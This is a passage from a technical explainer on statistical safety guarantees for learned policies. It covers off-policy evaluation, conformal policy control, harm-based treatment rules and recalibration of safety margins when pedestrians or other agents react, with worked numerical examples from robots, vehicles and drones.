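
where the bettor chooses λ beforehand, between 0 and 1/v. If v is the true average, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the money has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ dollars. The lower bound is the smallest v whose bettor has less than that.

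Suppose v and λ are both 0.5 and each reward is 1 for a safe passage and 0 otherwise. With the earlier planners, a safe passage through a narrow aisle has weight 2.5 and doubles the bettor's money. A safe passage through a wide aisle multiplies the money by 1.06, and an unsafe passage multiplies it by 0.75. However large the weight is, the bettor never loses more than on a zero reward, so the engineers don't need to know the largest possible weight.

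Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, extended the method to old policies that learn as they collect data. The bound holds for any number of cases, and its width depends on how much the weighted rewards actually vary rather than on the worst case. They give the example of a trial in which most patients have a one-in-five chance of receiving a new treatment, but a small high-risk group has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Most weights for the new treatment are 5, so a bound based on the maximum of 1,000 would be needlessly wide.

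The method also reduces noise by predicting each reward. The bettor uses w × (reward − prediction), plus the average prediction under the new policy. The bound stays valid even if the predictor is bad, and eventually becomes tighter if the predictor is good. However, the bettor can now lose money when weights are large, so the method limits the predictor's influence, and the bound can be wider at first.

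The action probabilities must still be known and the weights finite. This excludes old policies that always choose the action with the highest optimistic estimate, a common design for bandit algorithms. Contexts may drift over time, but past actions may not affect them, so the bound does not apply when workers adapt to the robot. When the data drift, the bound covers the policy's average value so far, which may differ from its future value.

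Another approach for bandits divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. This usually reduces the noise but introduces bias. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived a lower bound that allows for the bias. In their tests it was tighter than its main competitors and led to better choices of policy. (Choosing the best of many candidates on the same data needs a further correction.)

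### A range for the next outcome

Conformal off-policy prediction gives an interval for one outcome under the new policy. Zhang and colleagues show that an obvious way to select logged cases, which is to draw an action from the new policy for each case and keep the case if the drawn action matches the logged one, usually gives the wrong mix. In the aisle example, 80% of the matches are in wide aisles, although the new planner would choose wide aisles only half the time.

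They draw the action from a third policy, with probabilities proportional to the likelihood ratios. The ratios are 0.625 for wide aisles and 2.5 for narrow ones, so this policy picks wide aisles 20% of the time and narrow ones 80%. The drawn action then matches the logged one on wide aisles in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of all cases and on narrow aisles in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, so the matches are split evenly, as the new planner's choices would be. Some contexts produce more matches than others, and weighted conformal prediction corrects for that.

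If the old policy's probabilities are known, coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of cases. If the engineers estimate them, the guarantee holds only in the limit, as the data grow and the estimates converge to the true probabilities. Neither result requires a correct model of the outcomes.

The researchers tested the method on data from a video app's online experiment with two million daily users. A policy decided which users saw a pop-up recommending the search function, and the company knew the probabilities the policy used. The target was to cover 90% of outcomes, and four versions of the method covered between 89.6% and 91.0%. Two of these versions combine intervals from repeated draws, at a setting for which the theorem would guarantee only 80% coverage in the researchers' simulations.

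For a sequence of decisions, the method keeps a run only if every action matches. In the aisle example, 32% of cases match at each step, so about three runs in a thousand remain after five steps. Zhang and colleagues, who tested sequences of up to five decisions, call this the curse of horizon. Weighting all the runs instead of discarding some reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023) tried runs of 20 and 40 steps in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*. They averaged the weights of all runs with the same starting state and return, which smooths out some of the extremes. With the correct averages, coverage is exact for any sample size. But the averages depend on the environment as well as the policies, so the engineers must estimate them from data, and coverage can fall by half the average absolute error of the estimates.

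The test was an inventory problem in which the old policy ordered a random quantity 40% of the time and the new ones did so between 15% and 65% of the time. The conformal intervals had better coverage than a bootstrap method without a guarantee. At 40 steps, the bootstrap's coverage dropped quickly unless the two policies were similar. The researchers warn that a neural network may fail to learn the weights for long runs. Nearly all the weights are close to zero and a few are very large, so the network tends to output zero for everything.

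### Replacing part of the run with a model

Other methods avoid multiplying so many ratios by learning something about the environment. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) learns how the environment responds to actions, then bounds the average return by repeating the estimate on resampled data. It needs far less data than importance weighting, but its confidence level is only approximate. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) searches for all plausible functions that give the expected return from each state and action. Its bounds assume that the true function is in the class it searches. *CoinDICE* (2020) estimates a correction for differences in how often the policies reach each situation.

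A model can also be combined with weighting. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) does this for whole runs, with a predictor like the one in the bandit method. Strict bounds are possible, but the paper describes them as usually too pessimistic in practice, where people instead use normal approximations, which are valid only asymptotically.

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, use a model to predict the return of a single run that never ends. The return is a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, with γ below 1. Nobody can observe all of it, so the method fills in the rest:

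1. Train a model that predicts the distribution of the return from every state.
2. Cut the remaining logged runs into fragments of k steps. For each fragment, add up the observed discounted rewards and add a random draw from the model's prediction for everything after step k.
3. Draw a sample of fragments, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight. The weight corrects for the starting state and for the k actions.
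4. Compute each fragment's score, which is the distance between its filled-in return and the model's average prediction, and set the interval's width as in split conformal prediction.
5. Repeat the sampling 50 or 100 times and combine the intervals.

With an average squared ratio of 1.1 per step and k = 3, the squared action weight averages 1.33 instead of 117. In exchange, the guarantee depends on the model. As the number of calibration fragments grows, coverage is at least

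1 − α − ½E|ŵ − w| − √(2LγᵏD).

The first error term again comes from errors in the estimated weights ŵ. In the second, L is the highest density the return's distribution can have, and D is the model's expected error in the worst state, measured as the average distance the predicted returns would have to move to match the true distribution. A larger k shrinks the second term because the model matters less, but it makes the weights harder to estimate.

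More calibration data alone does not remove either term. Suppose returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5, so L is 0.16, and the model's error D is 0.1. With γ = 0.8, k = 3 and perfect weights, the second term is 0.128, so a 90% target guarantees about 77% coverage. Halving this term takes six or seven more steps at γ = 0.8 but 138 more at γ = 0.99, and the weights may be unusable after that many steps. The theorem also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next and that the environment's rules stay constant.

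Measured coverage was much better than such a bound guarantees. In a two-state problem with 400 runs of 30 steps and γ = 0.8, the off-policy intervals covered 87% of returns at k = 1, 91% at k = 2 and 94% at k = 8, while their average length grew from 7.57 to 9.26. The researchers recommend a k of 2 or 3. Intervals taken directly from the model covered too few returns. In a 20-step version of the problem, the method had better coverage and shorter intervals than Foffano and colleagues' method. On mountain car with γ = 0.99, coverage was close to 90% but varied more between repetitions.

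The policy changes in these tests were mild. In the two-state problem, the probabilities of switching state moved from 40% to 50% and from 80% to 70%. Even over all 30 steps, the squared weight would average at most about 6. The researchers also used accurate returns from long simulated runs to tune a setting in the rule for combining intervals. At k = 2, off-policy coverage ranged from 91% to 96% depending on this setting, and average interval length ranged from 8.07 to 10.17. A team that has only short logs of an old policy could not tune the setting this way.

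## How can a new policy be chosen without invalidating its guarantee?

The bounds in the previous section mostly concern one policy, chosen before anyone looked at the data. Engineers usually compare many policies and keep the best, which makes the chosen policy look safer than it is. Suppose 20 policies each fail in 10% of runs, and each gets 20 independent trials. The chance that a given policy never fails in its trials is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance that at least one of the 20 never fails is about 92.5%, so engineers who install the policy with the best record would usually install one with no observed failures, even though its true failure rate is 10%.

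The estimate for each policy can be unbiased, but picking the policy with the best estimate favours those whose estimates are too high by chance. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. As *Conformal Policy Control* points out, the problem grows when an agent keeps learning. The agent moves towards actions that it overrates and has little data on, so its next estimates contain even larger errors to exploit.

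### Asking for more evidence

Learn then Test, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2025, corrects for searching among many candidate policies. For each candidate, it tests the hypothesis that the policy is unsafe, meaning that its risk exceeds α. The p-value is an upper bound on the probability that an unsafe policy would perform at least as well on the data. The method then adjusts for the number of tests, so that the probability of passing even one unsafe candidate is at most δ. Engineers can choose any candidate that passes, for any reason, without invalidating this guarantee.

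The simplest adjustment divides δ by the number of candidates. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a single policy needs 29 trials without a failure. With 20 candidates, each needs 57, and with 1,000, each needs 94. The number of trials grows slowly because each additional trial without a failure multiplies the p-value by 0.9.

Engineers can avoid dividing δ among the candidates by testing them in a fixed order. They rank the candidates in advance from most to least cautious, test each at the full δ, and stop at the first one that does not pass. This procedure can approve an unsafe policy only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

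When the candidates are thresholds for one fixed model, a single calibration set can be used to evaluate all of them. Testing 1,000 policies directly, however, takes 94,000 runs, many of them with policies that are in fact dangerous. Reweighting old runs avoids having to run those policies, but choosing the least conservative policy that still looks safe on the reweighted data reintroduces selection bias.

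### Capping the new policy

*Conformal Policy Control* makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. It needs a safe policy, meaning one whose risk is already at most α, and a new policy that performs better but may be unsafe. The method creates a range of policies between the two, and uses the safe policy's records to decide how far to go:

1. Run the safe policy π₀, record its actions and losses, and set part of the record aside for calibration.
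2. Train the new policy π on the rest, by any method.
3. Pick a cap β. For each action, take the smaller of π(a|x) and β × π₀(a|x), then rescale these values so that they add up to 1. This gives the capped policy.
4. Weight each calibration loss by the probability of its action under the capped policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Add one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, B, and the largest weight the next case could have. The weighted average of all these losses is the adjusted risk.
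5. Start with a β so small that the capped policy equals the safe one. Raise β until the adjusted risk reaches α, and stop there.

Suppose the warehouse robot meets a worker and can either wait, which is harmless, or squeeze past, which violates a constraint 30% of the time. The safe policy squeezes past with probability 0.1 and the new one with probability 0.8. At β = 1, the smaller of the two policies' probabilities is 0.1 for squeezing past and 0.2 for waiting. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 1/3 and 2/3, so the risk is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.10.

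| Cap β | Probability of squeezing past | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 or less | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 8 or more (uncapped) | 0.80 | 0.24 |

A cap of 1 does not reproduce the safe policy, because the rescaling makes squeezing past 3.3 times as likely as before.

The engineers do not know the risks in the table and must work from records. Say they have 200 calibration encounters. The robot squeezed past in 20 of them and violated the constraint in six. For β between 0.22 and 8, each squeeze has weight β and each wait has weight 0.2/0.9, because the rescaling factor cancels. The imaginary case also has weight β. The adjusted risk is therefore

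(6β + β) / (20β + 180 × 0.2/0.9 + β) = 7β / (21β + 40),

which reaches 0.10 at β = 0.82. The capped policy squeezes past 29% of the time, and its true risk is 8.7%. With only 20 encounters, including two squeezes and one violation, β would stop at 0.24 and the robot would behave almost exactly as it did before.

To follow the capped policy, the robot's software draws an action from the new policy. It always accepts a wait but accepts a squeeze only about 10% of the time, and it draws again whenever it rejects one. At β = 0.82, this takes an average of 3.6 draws per action. The new policy needs no retraining, so the same pair of policies works for users with different values of α.

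Learn then Test and the related Seldonian algorithms can reject the uncapped policy, but unlike conformal policy control, they cannot turn a rejected policy into an acceptable one. Seldonian algorithms return a policy only if there is strong evidence that it meets the user's constraints. However, both approaches give a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, whereas conformal policy control limits only the average risk.

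### When more caution does not help

Standard conformal risk control assumes that more caution never raises the loss, and a cap on a policy breaks this assumption. If the new policy favours a safer action than the old ones, tightening the cap brings back the old actions and raises the risk.

Searching from the cautious end and stopping at the first failure helps, because every setting up to that point has passed. It is still not enough. *Conformal Policy Control* proves this with an example in which three cases are equally likely to come next. Here it is with α = 0.10 and losses of at most 0.15:

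| | Setting 1 (boldest) | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Safest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on case A | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on case B | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on case C | 0.075 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0 |

Every setting has an average loss of at most 0.10, the target, so any setting fixed in advance would meet it. But the rule chooses a setting by calibrating on two cases and reserving a loss of 0.15 for the third. A setting passes if the two known losses add up to at most 0.15 at that setting and at every safer one. If A comes next, the rule calibrates on B and C and picks setting 1. It picks setting 2 if B comes next and setting 3 if C comes next. Each case has its highest loss at the setting picked using the other two, so the next case always has a loss of 0.15, which is 1.5 times the target.

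The rule fails here because the setting it chooses jumps whenever one case replaces another. If the setting barely moves and the loss changes gradually with it, the expected loss on the next case cannot be much higher than the loss on the cases the rule saw. For exchangeable data, the paper proves that the expected loss is at most α + K × ε, where ε is the average distance the setting moves when one case replaces another, and K is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the setting.

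*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* derives a similar result from how much the risk changes when one case is removed from the data used to choose the rule. Its general bound allows losses to jump, as long as one setting always has zero loss. With 101 candidate settings, the bound adds about 7.5 percentage points to α for 1,000 independent cases and 0.8 points for 100,000. If the loss is smooth and the average loss crosses α steeply, the extra term shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/n.

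The same paper applies the idea to the error rate among accepted answers, which a stricter confidence threshold can raise by removing correct answers. Let K now be the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the ranking by confidence when one case is left out. For α below one half, the joint probability of accepting an answer and being wrong is at most α times the share accepted, plus

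2(1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

At α = 0.1, with 1,000 cases and an average K of 5, this term is 0.9 percentage points. Converting it to an error rate among accepted answers requires dividing it by the share of cases accepted, a step the paper's corollary leaves out. For a system that accepts only 13.6% of cases, like the question-answering agent described earlier, the term becomes 6.6 points.

### The guarantee for a capped policy

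For conformal policy control, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε is now the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. In the robot example, B is 1 and α is 0.1, so the multiplier is 0.9. With the 200 encounters above, ε is about 0.026, and the guaranteed limit is 12.3% instead of 10%. Most of the instability comes from the six violations, because leaving one of them out moves β by 23%. With 2,000 encounters in the same proportions, the limit falls to about 10.2%.

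The bound for adjusting a loss threshold requires the loss to change gradually, which depends on the environment and may be impossible to check. Capping a policy avoids this problem because only the agent's own action probabilities must change gradually, and the cap ensures that they do. Doubling β can at most double or halve the probability of any action. In the table, increasing β from 1 to 2 raises the probability of squeezing past from 0.33 to 0.50.

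The value of ε is still unknown because it depends on how the data vary. Engineers can estimate it by leaving out cases and recomputing β, but then the extra term is also an estimate. A small number of recorded violations is a warning sign.

### Medical answers, active learning and sequence design

The researchers first tested the generalised risk control without a policy to cap. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered nearly 5,000 medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The method deletes claims whose confidence score is below a threshold, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. Raising the threshold can increase this share if most of the newly deleted claims are true.

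Over 25 random splits, with targets from 0.5% to 10%, the share of false claims stayed at or below the target. The method kept at least as many true claims as its two competitors, and often many more. Learn then Test kept fewer because its high-probability guarantee is stronger. The other competitor replaced each answer's loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold, which restores the standard assumption but is very cautious.

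GPT-3.5-Turbo also labeled whether each claim agreed with a reference answer, so the test measures errors according to its labels. The theorem with K gives no useful bound here because the loss jumps each time the threshold passes a claim's score, so the good results are only empirical.

The second experiment capped a policy for active learning. The agent picked records from a dataset to improve a prediction model, preferring those it was most uncertain about. Records with unusual combinations of values often violated an artificial constraint, so the agent tended to pick records that violated it. At α = 0.2, the capped agent kept its violation rate at the target on all three datasets, which covered robot arms, aerofoil noise and medical spending. Its predictions still improved, and in some cases became more accurate than the uncapped agent's.

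Each of these tests began with about ten calibration cases. With so few, a β fails at α = 0.2 whenever the next case could have more than 2.5 times the average weight, even if the record contains no violations. The agent must therefore stay close to the safe policy at first.

In the third experiment, a small language model designed sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for protein design. Any sequence containing a forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols was worthless. Over 20 rounds of training without a cap, the share of worthless sequences rose above 80%. With a cap, this share stayed close to the chosen α while the designs continued to improve. When α was above 0.6, the designs were slightly better than without a cap, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations.

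In a fourth test, a standard optimiser that learns a constraint as it searches exceeded the 40% target for constraint violations at all three of its settings. The capped version stayed well below 40% and found solutions that were as good or better.

These targets make sense when a violation wastes a measurement, but they are far too loose when it injures someone. At α = 0.01, a capped policy that could make some action 3.3 times as common needs at least 330 calibration cases, with no violations among them.

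### From exact weights to estimated ones

The theorem in *Conformal Policy Control* assumes exact weights over every possible order of the data, which nobody can compute after a few rounds. The experiments instead treat all past cases as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies, ignoring that each policy depended on earlier results. The software also estimates the largest possible weight of the next case by taking the maximum over a sample of proposed actions. If the sample misses a rare action with a much larger weight, the adjusted risk is too low. The paper gives no bound on the error from either shortcut.

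In the first round, engineers can avoid both shortcuts because all the calibration data come from the safe policy. Each weight is then an ordinary likelihood ratio, and the cap itself limits the next case's weight to β before rescaling, as in the robot example. The shortcuts matter from the second round on, when capped policies have produced some of the data.

Like other reweighting methods, this one needs a stable environment. The policy may change the mix of actions, but the mix of contexts and the consequences of each action in a given context must stay the same. Workers who react to the robot can break this condition.

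Finally, the software must be able to compute the probability of each action under both policies. For a language model, the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The theorem requires all the policies to allow the same actions, so it does not cover a planner that always takes the best option. Mixing in a small share of the safe policy's choices can fix this.

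Long physical runs are also harder to handle because a robot cannot take back a delivery after seeing how the workers react, whereas software can reject a whole text or protein sequence and draw another before anything happens. The engineers could cap the likelihood ratio at each step, but the ratios would again multiply over the run.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

Unlike a robot's violation of a distance limit, harm to a patient may not be visible afterwards, because it depends on what would have happened without the treatment. Jin and Egami (2026) developed a method for this kind of harm in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. In their example, a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, so a policy that maximises the average outcome would treat everyone.

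One method covers the choice of whether to treat a person when the outcome is either good or bad. Treatment causes harm if the person has a bad outcome with it but would have had a good one without it. For each new person, the method tests the hypothesis that treatment would cause harm by computing a conformal p-value from past cases. It assigns treatment only if the p-value is at most α. The probability that a new person is both treated and harmed by the treatment is then at most α.

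Past data show only one of the two outcomes for each person, so nobody can label the harmful cases directly. The method instead labels possible cases of harm, which are treated people who did badly and untreated people who did well. Harm is ruled out for everyone else. The method then calibrates on whichever group, treated or untreated, gives the tighter limit on harm. If 5% of similar people do badly with treatment and 60% do well without it, treatment can harm at most 5% of them, so the treated group is more informative.

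In a randomised experiment, where the researchers know each person's probability of treatment, the guarantee holds for any sample size and any outcome model. If doctors or patients chose the treatment, the method must estimate those probabilities. The excess harm then disappears only as the data grow, provided either the treatment model or the outcome model becomes accurate. The records must also contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. Jin and Egami applied the method to an AI intervention meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

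Like the limit on accepted runs that fail, α limits harm as a share of everyone, including people the policy leaves untreated. At α = 0.05, a policy that treats 100 people out of 1,000 could harm half of them without breaking the guarantee. Treating a random 5% of people would also satisfy the guarantee, so it must come with evidence that the policy chooses well whom to treat. The researchers show that, with accurate outcome models, their method approaches the best average outcome possible under the harm limit.

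The two methods can classify the same event differently. If the robot has a near miss that it would also have had under the old policy, that is a violation under conformal policy control but not a harm under Jin and Egami's criterion, because the new policy made nothing worse. A hospital replacing an accepted treatment might prefer Jin and Egami's criterion, but a regulator who limits the total number of collisions would not.

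*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) uses a similar comparison during Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best option in few trials by modelling the results so far. The method requires each new option to do at most ω worse than the standard of care would have done in the same case.

Since nobody observes the standard-of-care outcome, the method uses a conformal upper limit for it, which is too low with probability at most ε. The new option must come within ω of that limit. A separate rule makes the search more cautious after each violation, and aims for a violation rate of

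α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε).

At α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this leaves a budget of about 4% for violations that the system can detect. The formula assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, but subtracting ε from α gives almost the same budget without that assumption.

The theorem states a limit on the probability of a violation at each step, but the rule that adjusts the caution controls the share of violations over the whole search. It is therefore safer to interpret the guarantee as a limit on that share. If the calibration data came from another policy or group of patients, the upper limit also depends on correct weights.

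Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction, where they could compute what the standard choice would have produced, and on film recommendations. The method kept violations below the allowed rate in both tests, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation far exceeded it. Only a few of the violations it flagged were real, so it was more cautious than necessary. When the limits are wide or ω is small, it often falls back on the standard of care. Comparing with several standards makes this worse, because each estimated outcome uses part of the error budget. With four estimated outcomes at ε = 0.01 each, a total budget of 5% leaves only about 1% for detected violations.

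## What happens when people and other agents react to the policy?

Capping a policy is not enough when people change their behaviour in response to it. For example, engineers might calibrate a self-driving vehicle's safety margin on records of pedestrians. The margin makes the vehicle brake earlier and pass at a greater distance. Pedestrians then walk differently, so the records no longer describe them. Recalibrating gives a new margin, which changes the driving again.

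A calibrated margin can make a safe system unsafe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a simple system that can be pictured as a vehicle near a cliff. The model of the vehicle has the controls reversed, so commands that should move it away from the cliff move it closer. During calibration, the vehicle always receives the same small command, which happens to move it away from the cliff, and every run is safe. But the model's errors are large, so the calibrated margin is large too. To satisfy that margin, the controller gives a large command in the direction that is safe according to the model, and every run goes over the cliff.

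### Why action probabilities are not enough

The likelihood ratios in off-policy evaluation are correct only if pedestrians respond to each situation and action as they did before. If their responses change, the vehicle's action probabilities are no longer enough to compute the ratios.

In an invented example, a vehicle's old policy slows down in a random half of its encounters with pedestrians. Pedestrians step out in front of the vehicle in 10% of the encounters where it slows and 2% of those where it doesn't. A new policy slows in 90% of encounters, so reweighting the old records predicts that people will step out in 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2% of encounters. But after a few weeks people learn that the vehicle nearly always gives way, and they step out 30% of the time whether or not it slows.

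The correct weight for a pedestrian who steps out in front of a slowing vehicle would include an extra factor of 30/10 = 3. Nobody can compute that factor from the vehicle's software or observe it before installing the new policy. More data from the old policy would make the 9.2% estimate more precise but no closer to 30%.

### Repeating the calibration

An obvious remedy is to recalibrate after each change and hope that the process settles. Suppose that when the vehicle uses a margin of m metres, pedestrians react in a way that requires a margin of 0.5 + 0.4m metres. A margin that produces the behaviour it was designed for is called a fixed point. Here it satisfies m = 0.5 + 0.4m, so m = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83 m. Each recalibration shrinks the gap between the margin and this value by 60%, so the margin settles there from any starting point.

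The margin settles because the slope, 0.4, is below 1. If the slope were 1, each round would add another 0.5 m, and if it were 1.2, the additions would grow each round. Eventually no route would leave enough room, and the vehicle would stay parked.

Even if the margin eventually settles, it can be too small in earlier rounds. If the vehicle starts without a margin, its next margin is 0.5 m, but the resulting behaviour requires 0.7 m. Starting with a large margin avoids the problem in this example, but not always. Suppose pedestrians move more erratically when the vehicle passes close to them, so that a current margin of m metres makes the necessary margin 1.5 − 0.5m metres. At a margin of 2 m, 0.5 m appears to be enough, but once the margin is reduced to 0.5 m, the vehicle needs 1.25 m. The margin eventually settles at 1 m, but every second margin before then is too small.

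*Who Moved My Distribution?* proves that repeated calibration converges under a condition of this kind, which does not guarantee coverage after each update.

### Adding room for the reaction

To keep every round safe, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, add an allowance for how much people could react to the next change. Robust conformal prediction also enlarges the threshold, but for a shift whose size the engineers specify. Here the size follows from the planned change in driving:

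1. Start with a radius around the pedestrian's predicted path that is known to be safe.
2. Drive n runs with the current plan. The score of each run is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions.
3. Compute a threshold q that covers at least 1 − α of runs under the current plan, with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Choose a new radius r that is at least q + β × (the largest change in any command between the current plan and the plan that r would lead to).
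5. Drive with the new plan and repeat.

The sensitivity bound β is an upper limit on how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the vehicle's commands, if everything else about the run, including the pedestrian's intentions, stays the same. The paper derives β from limits on how strongly each position can depend on the positions and commands just before it.

If the path moves by at most a distance M, the score rises by at most M, so every run that would have stayed within q under the old plan stays within q + M under the new one. This proves the theorem. If the planner finds a route that stays clear of the whole enlarged region, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration runs, the new plan breaks the safety constraint in at most a fraction α of runs.

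In the 2026 work on controllers, the score is the largest error of the vehicle's own model during a run. The sensitivity assumption applies directly to this score, so from the same starting state, switching policies can raise it by at most a known amount ρ. The theorem has the same form, with q + ρ as the new threshold. The controller uses this threshold in a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe region. The first controller need not be safe, but if it isn't, the guarantee starts with the second.

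In step 4, the allowance depends on the new plan, which depends on the radius. The software can try many radii and replan for each, or it can use a shortcut. Let κ be the most that a score can rise for each metre of change in the radius. If q is no larger than the current radius r, the next radius is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ).

If q is larger, the formula is (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ to be below 1. In the first pedestrian example, κ is 0.4, and the margins develop as follows:

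| Round | Recalibration only, from 0 m | Recalibration only, from 2 m | With the allowance, from 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The allowance slows the approach to 0.83 m. In the example with erratic pedestrians, it prevents the dangerous step, because the margin goes directly from 2 m to (0.5 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5 = 1 m.

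Both papers prove convergence for κ below 1/3, up to an error caused by limited data. If the radius starts above the fixed point and the thresholds are exact, any κ below 1 is enough. The radius then approaches the fixed point from above, and each round closes at least a fraction (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) of the gap.

### Pedestrians, drones and a maze

The first test simulated a car and a pedestrian for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The car's presence pushed the pedestrian away at up to 1 m/s, and the researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the prediction model. Each episode had 1,000 runs, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With the allowance, the radius shrank to about 0.78 and coverage stayed at or above the 90% target. With recalibration alone, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered once the radius had stabilised. A radius calibrated only once stayed at about 0.54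 and covered almost no runs. It gave the car a more efficient route, so a team that looks only at performance might prefer it.

In the second test, one drone flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m in five updates, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. The researchers set κ to 0.6, a value their convergence theorem does not cover, though the radius did start high. None of the methods had a collision, even those without an allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had also learned to avoid collisions, so their behaviour hardly changed.

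This test's guarantee also has a flaw. The software computes a separate threshold for each of the five drones and uses the largest. Each drone may leave its region in up to 10% of runs, so the theorem guarantees only 50% coverage for all five together. Measured coverage stayed above 90%, but scoring each run by its worst drone would have guaranteed 90% coverage for all five.

The controller paper tested a vehicle in a maze of 17 obstacles, where model errors grew near the obstacles. The target was to cover the error in 90% of runs. Margins calibrated once covered it in 66.8%, recalibration alone in 87.2%, and recalibration with the allowance in 99.8%. Again, the vehicle hit nothing under any of the three methods. Covering the model error is enough for safety but not always necessary, so these results provide little evidence about how many collisions the allowance prevents.

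### Teams of robots

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* provides better evidence on collisions. It extends the method to teams whose members react to one another. Each mission counts as one data point for each type of robot. Users can also allow some robots to exceed their margins. If one of five may do so, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five robots' scores. A 90% guarantee for missions then means that a randomly chosen robot stays within its margin with probability at least 0.9 × 4/5 = 72%.

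The robots compute the scores and thresholds by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer. The team updates the margins for all robot types together, because a new margin for ground robots can also affect the drones. If no combination of margins leaves enough room for the reactions, the team returns to its original margins, which the theorem assumes are safe.

In the formation test, ground robots and drones moved together around obstacles. The allowance kept coverage above the 90% target. Without it, coverage fell below the target after the first update and more robots collided. Treating each robot separately also failed for the drones after the fifth update, because it ignored changes in the other robots' margins.

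The most careful test of the sensitivity assumption used six drones sharing a load. The system's equations gave bounds of 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones, and every simulated comparison stayed below them. The light drones' margin fell from 1.5 to 0.159 newtons, while the heavy drones' margin fell only to 1.481. These final margins covered 99.93% of missions for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones.

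For the other two tasks, the paper simply sets the sensitivities, at 9.4 and 10.3 for the formation and 1.6 and 11.6 for tracking a target. Such large values are cautious, but they limit how the margin can change. At a sensitivity of 9.4, each update can close at most 1/10.4, or about 10%, of the gap between the current margin and the threshold. If the data show that a margin is too small, the method can't enlarge it gradually, because each unit added would require an allowance of 9.4 more units. It can only return to the original margin.

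### When the whole population adapts

If a bank announces which features it rewards in loan applicants, people change those features, and the bank's data go out of date. Researchers call predictions performative when using them changes the population or the outcomes they are supposed to predict. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts risk control to this setting.

The bank starts with a threshold λ so strict that it approves nobody automatically, and then relaxes it step by step. At each step it collects new data under the current threshold and picks the lowest new one for which

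average loss + c + τ × (old λ − new λ) ≤ α.

Here c allows for sampling error and τ allows for the applicants' reaction. With τ = 1.38, relaxing the threshold by 0.1 in one step uses 0.138 of a risk budget of 0.3. The next step starts with fresh data, so the bank no longer needs the allowance for the previous change.

The sensitivity assumption concerns the distribution of losses instead of individual runs. When the threshold changes, the losses may move on average by at most γ times the change, and τ must be at least γ. This is easier to satisfy than a bound on each person's behavior, because people may react in any way that leaves the distribution of losses nearly the same.

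In a simulation based on real credit records, applicants lowered their predicted risk of default by 0.3 whenever this would get them approved. The measured γ was at most 1.38, and each step used 2,000 cases. Risk stayed within the limit for every τ above γ and for some values below it. The limit was loose. Half the applicants in the data were defaulters, so a risk of 0.3 means automatically approving 60% of the defaulters. The sampling allowance was also a large-sample approximation, although the theorem permits an exact one.

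Li and colleagues also control the average of the worst 10% of losses. This requires a τ ten times as large as γ, because a shift could fall entirely on those cases.

### Can the sensitivity be measured safely?

Everything so far depends on β, κ or γ, and engineers rarely know any of them. Deriving β from equations requires a model of how people react, and the derived value grows exponentially with the length of the run. For the simulated pedestrian, the formula gives a β of about 190 even if the car always stays 0.8 m away. Changing the car's speed by 0.1 m/s would then add 19 m to the radius, although the car can push this pedestrian by at most 5 m over the entire run.

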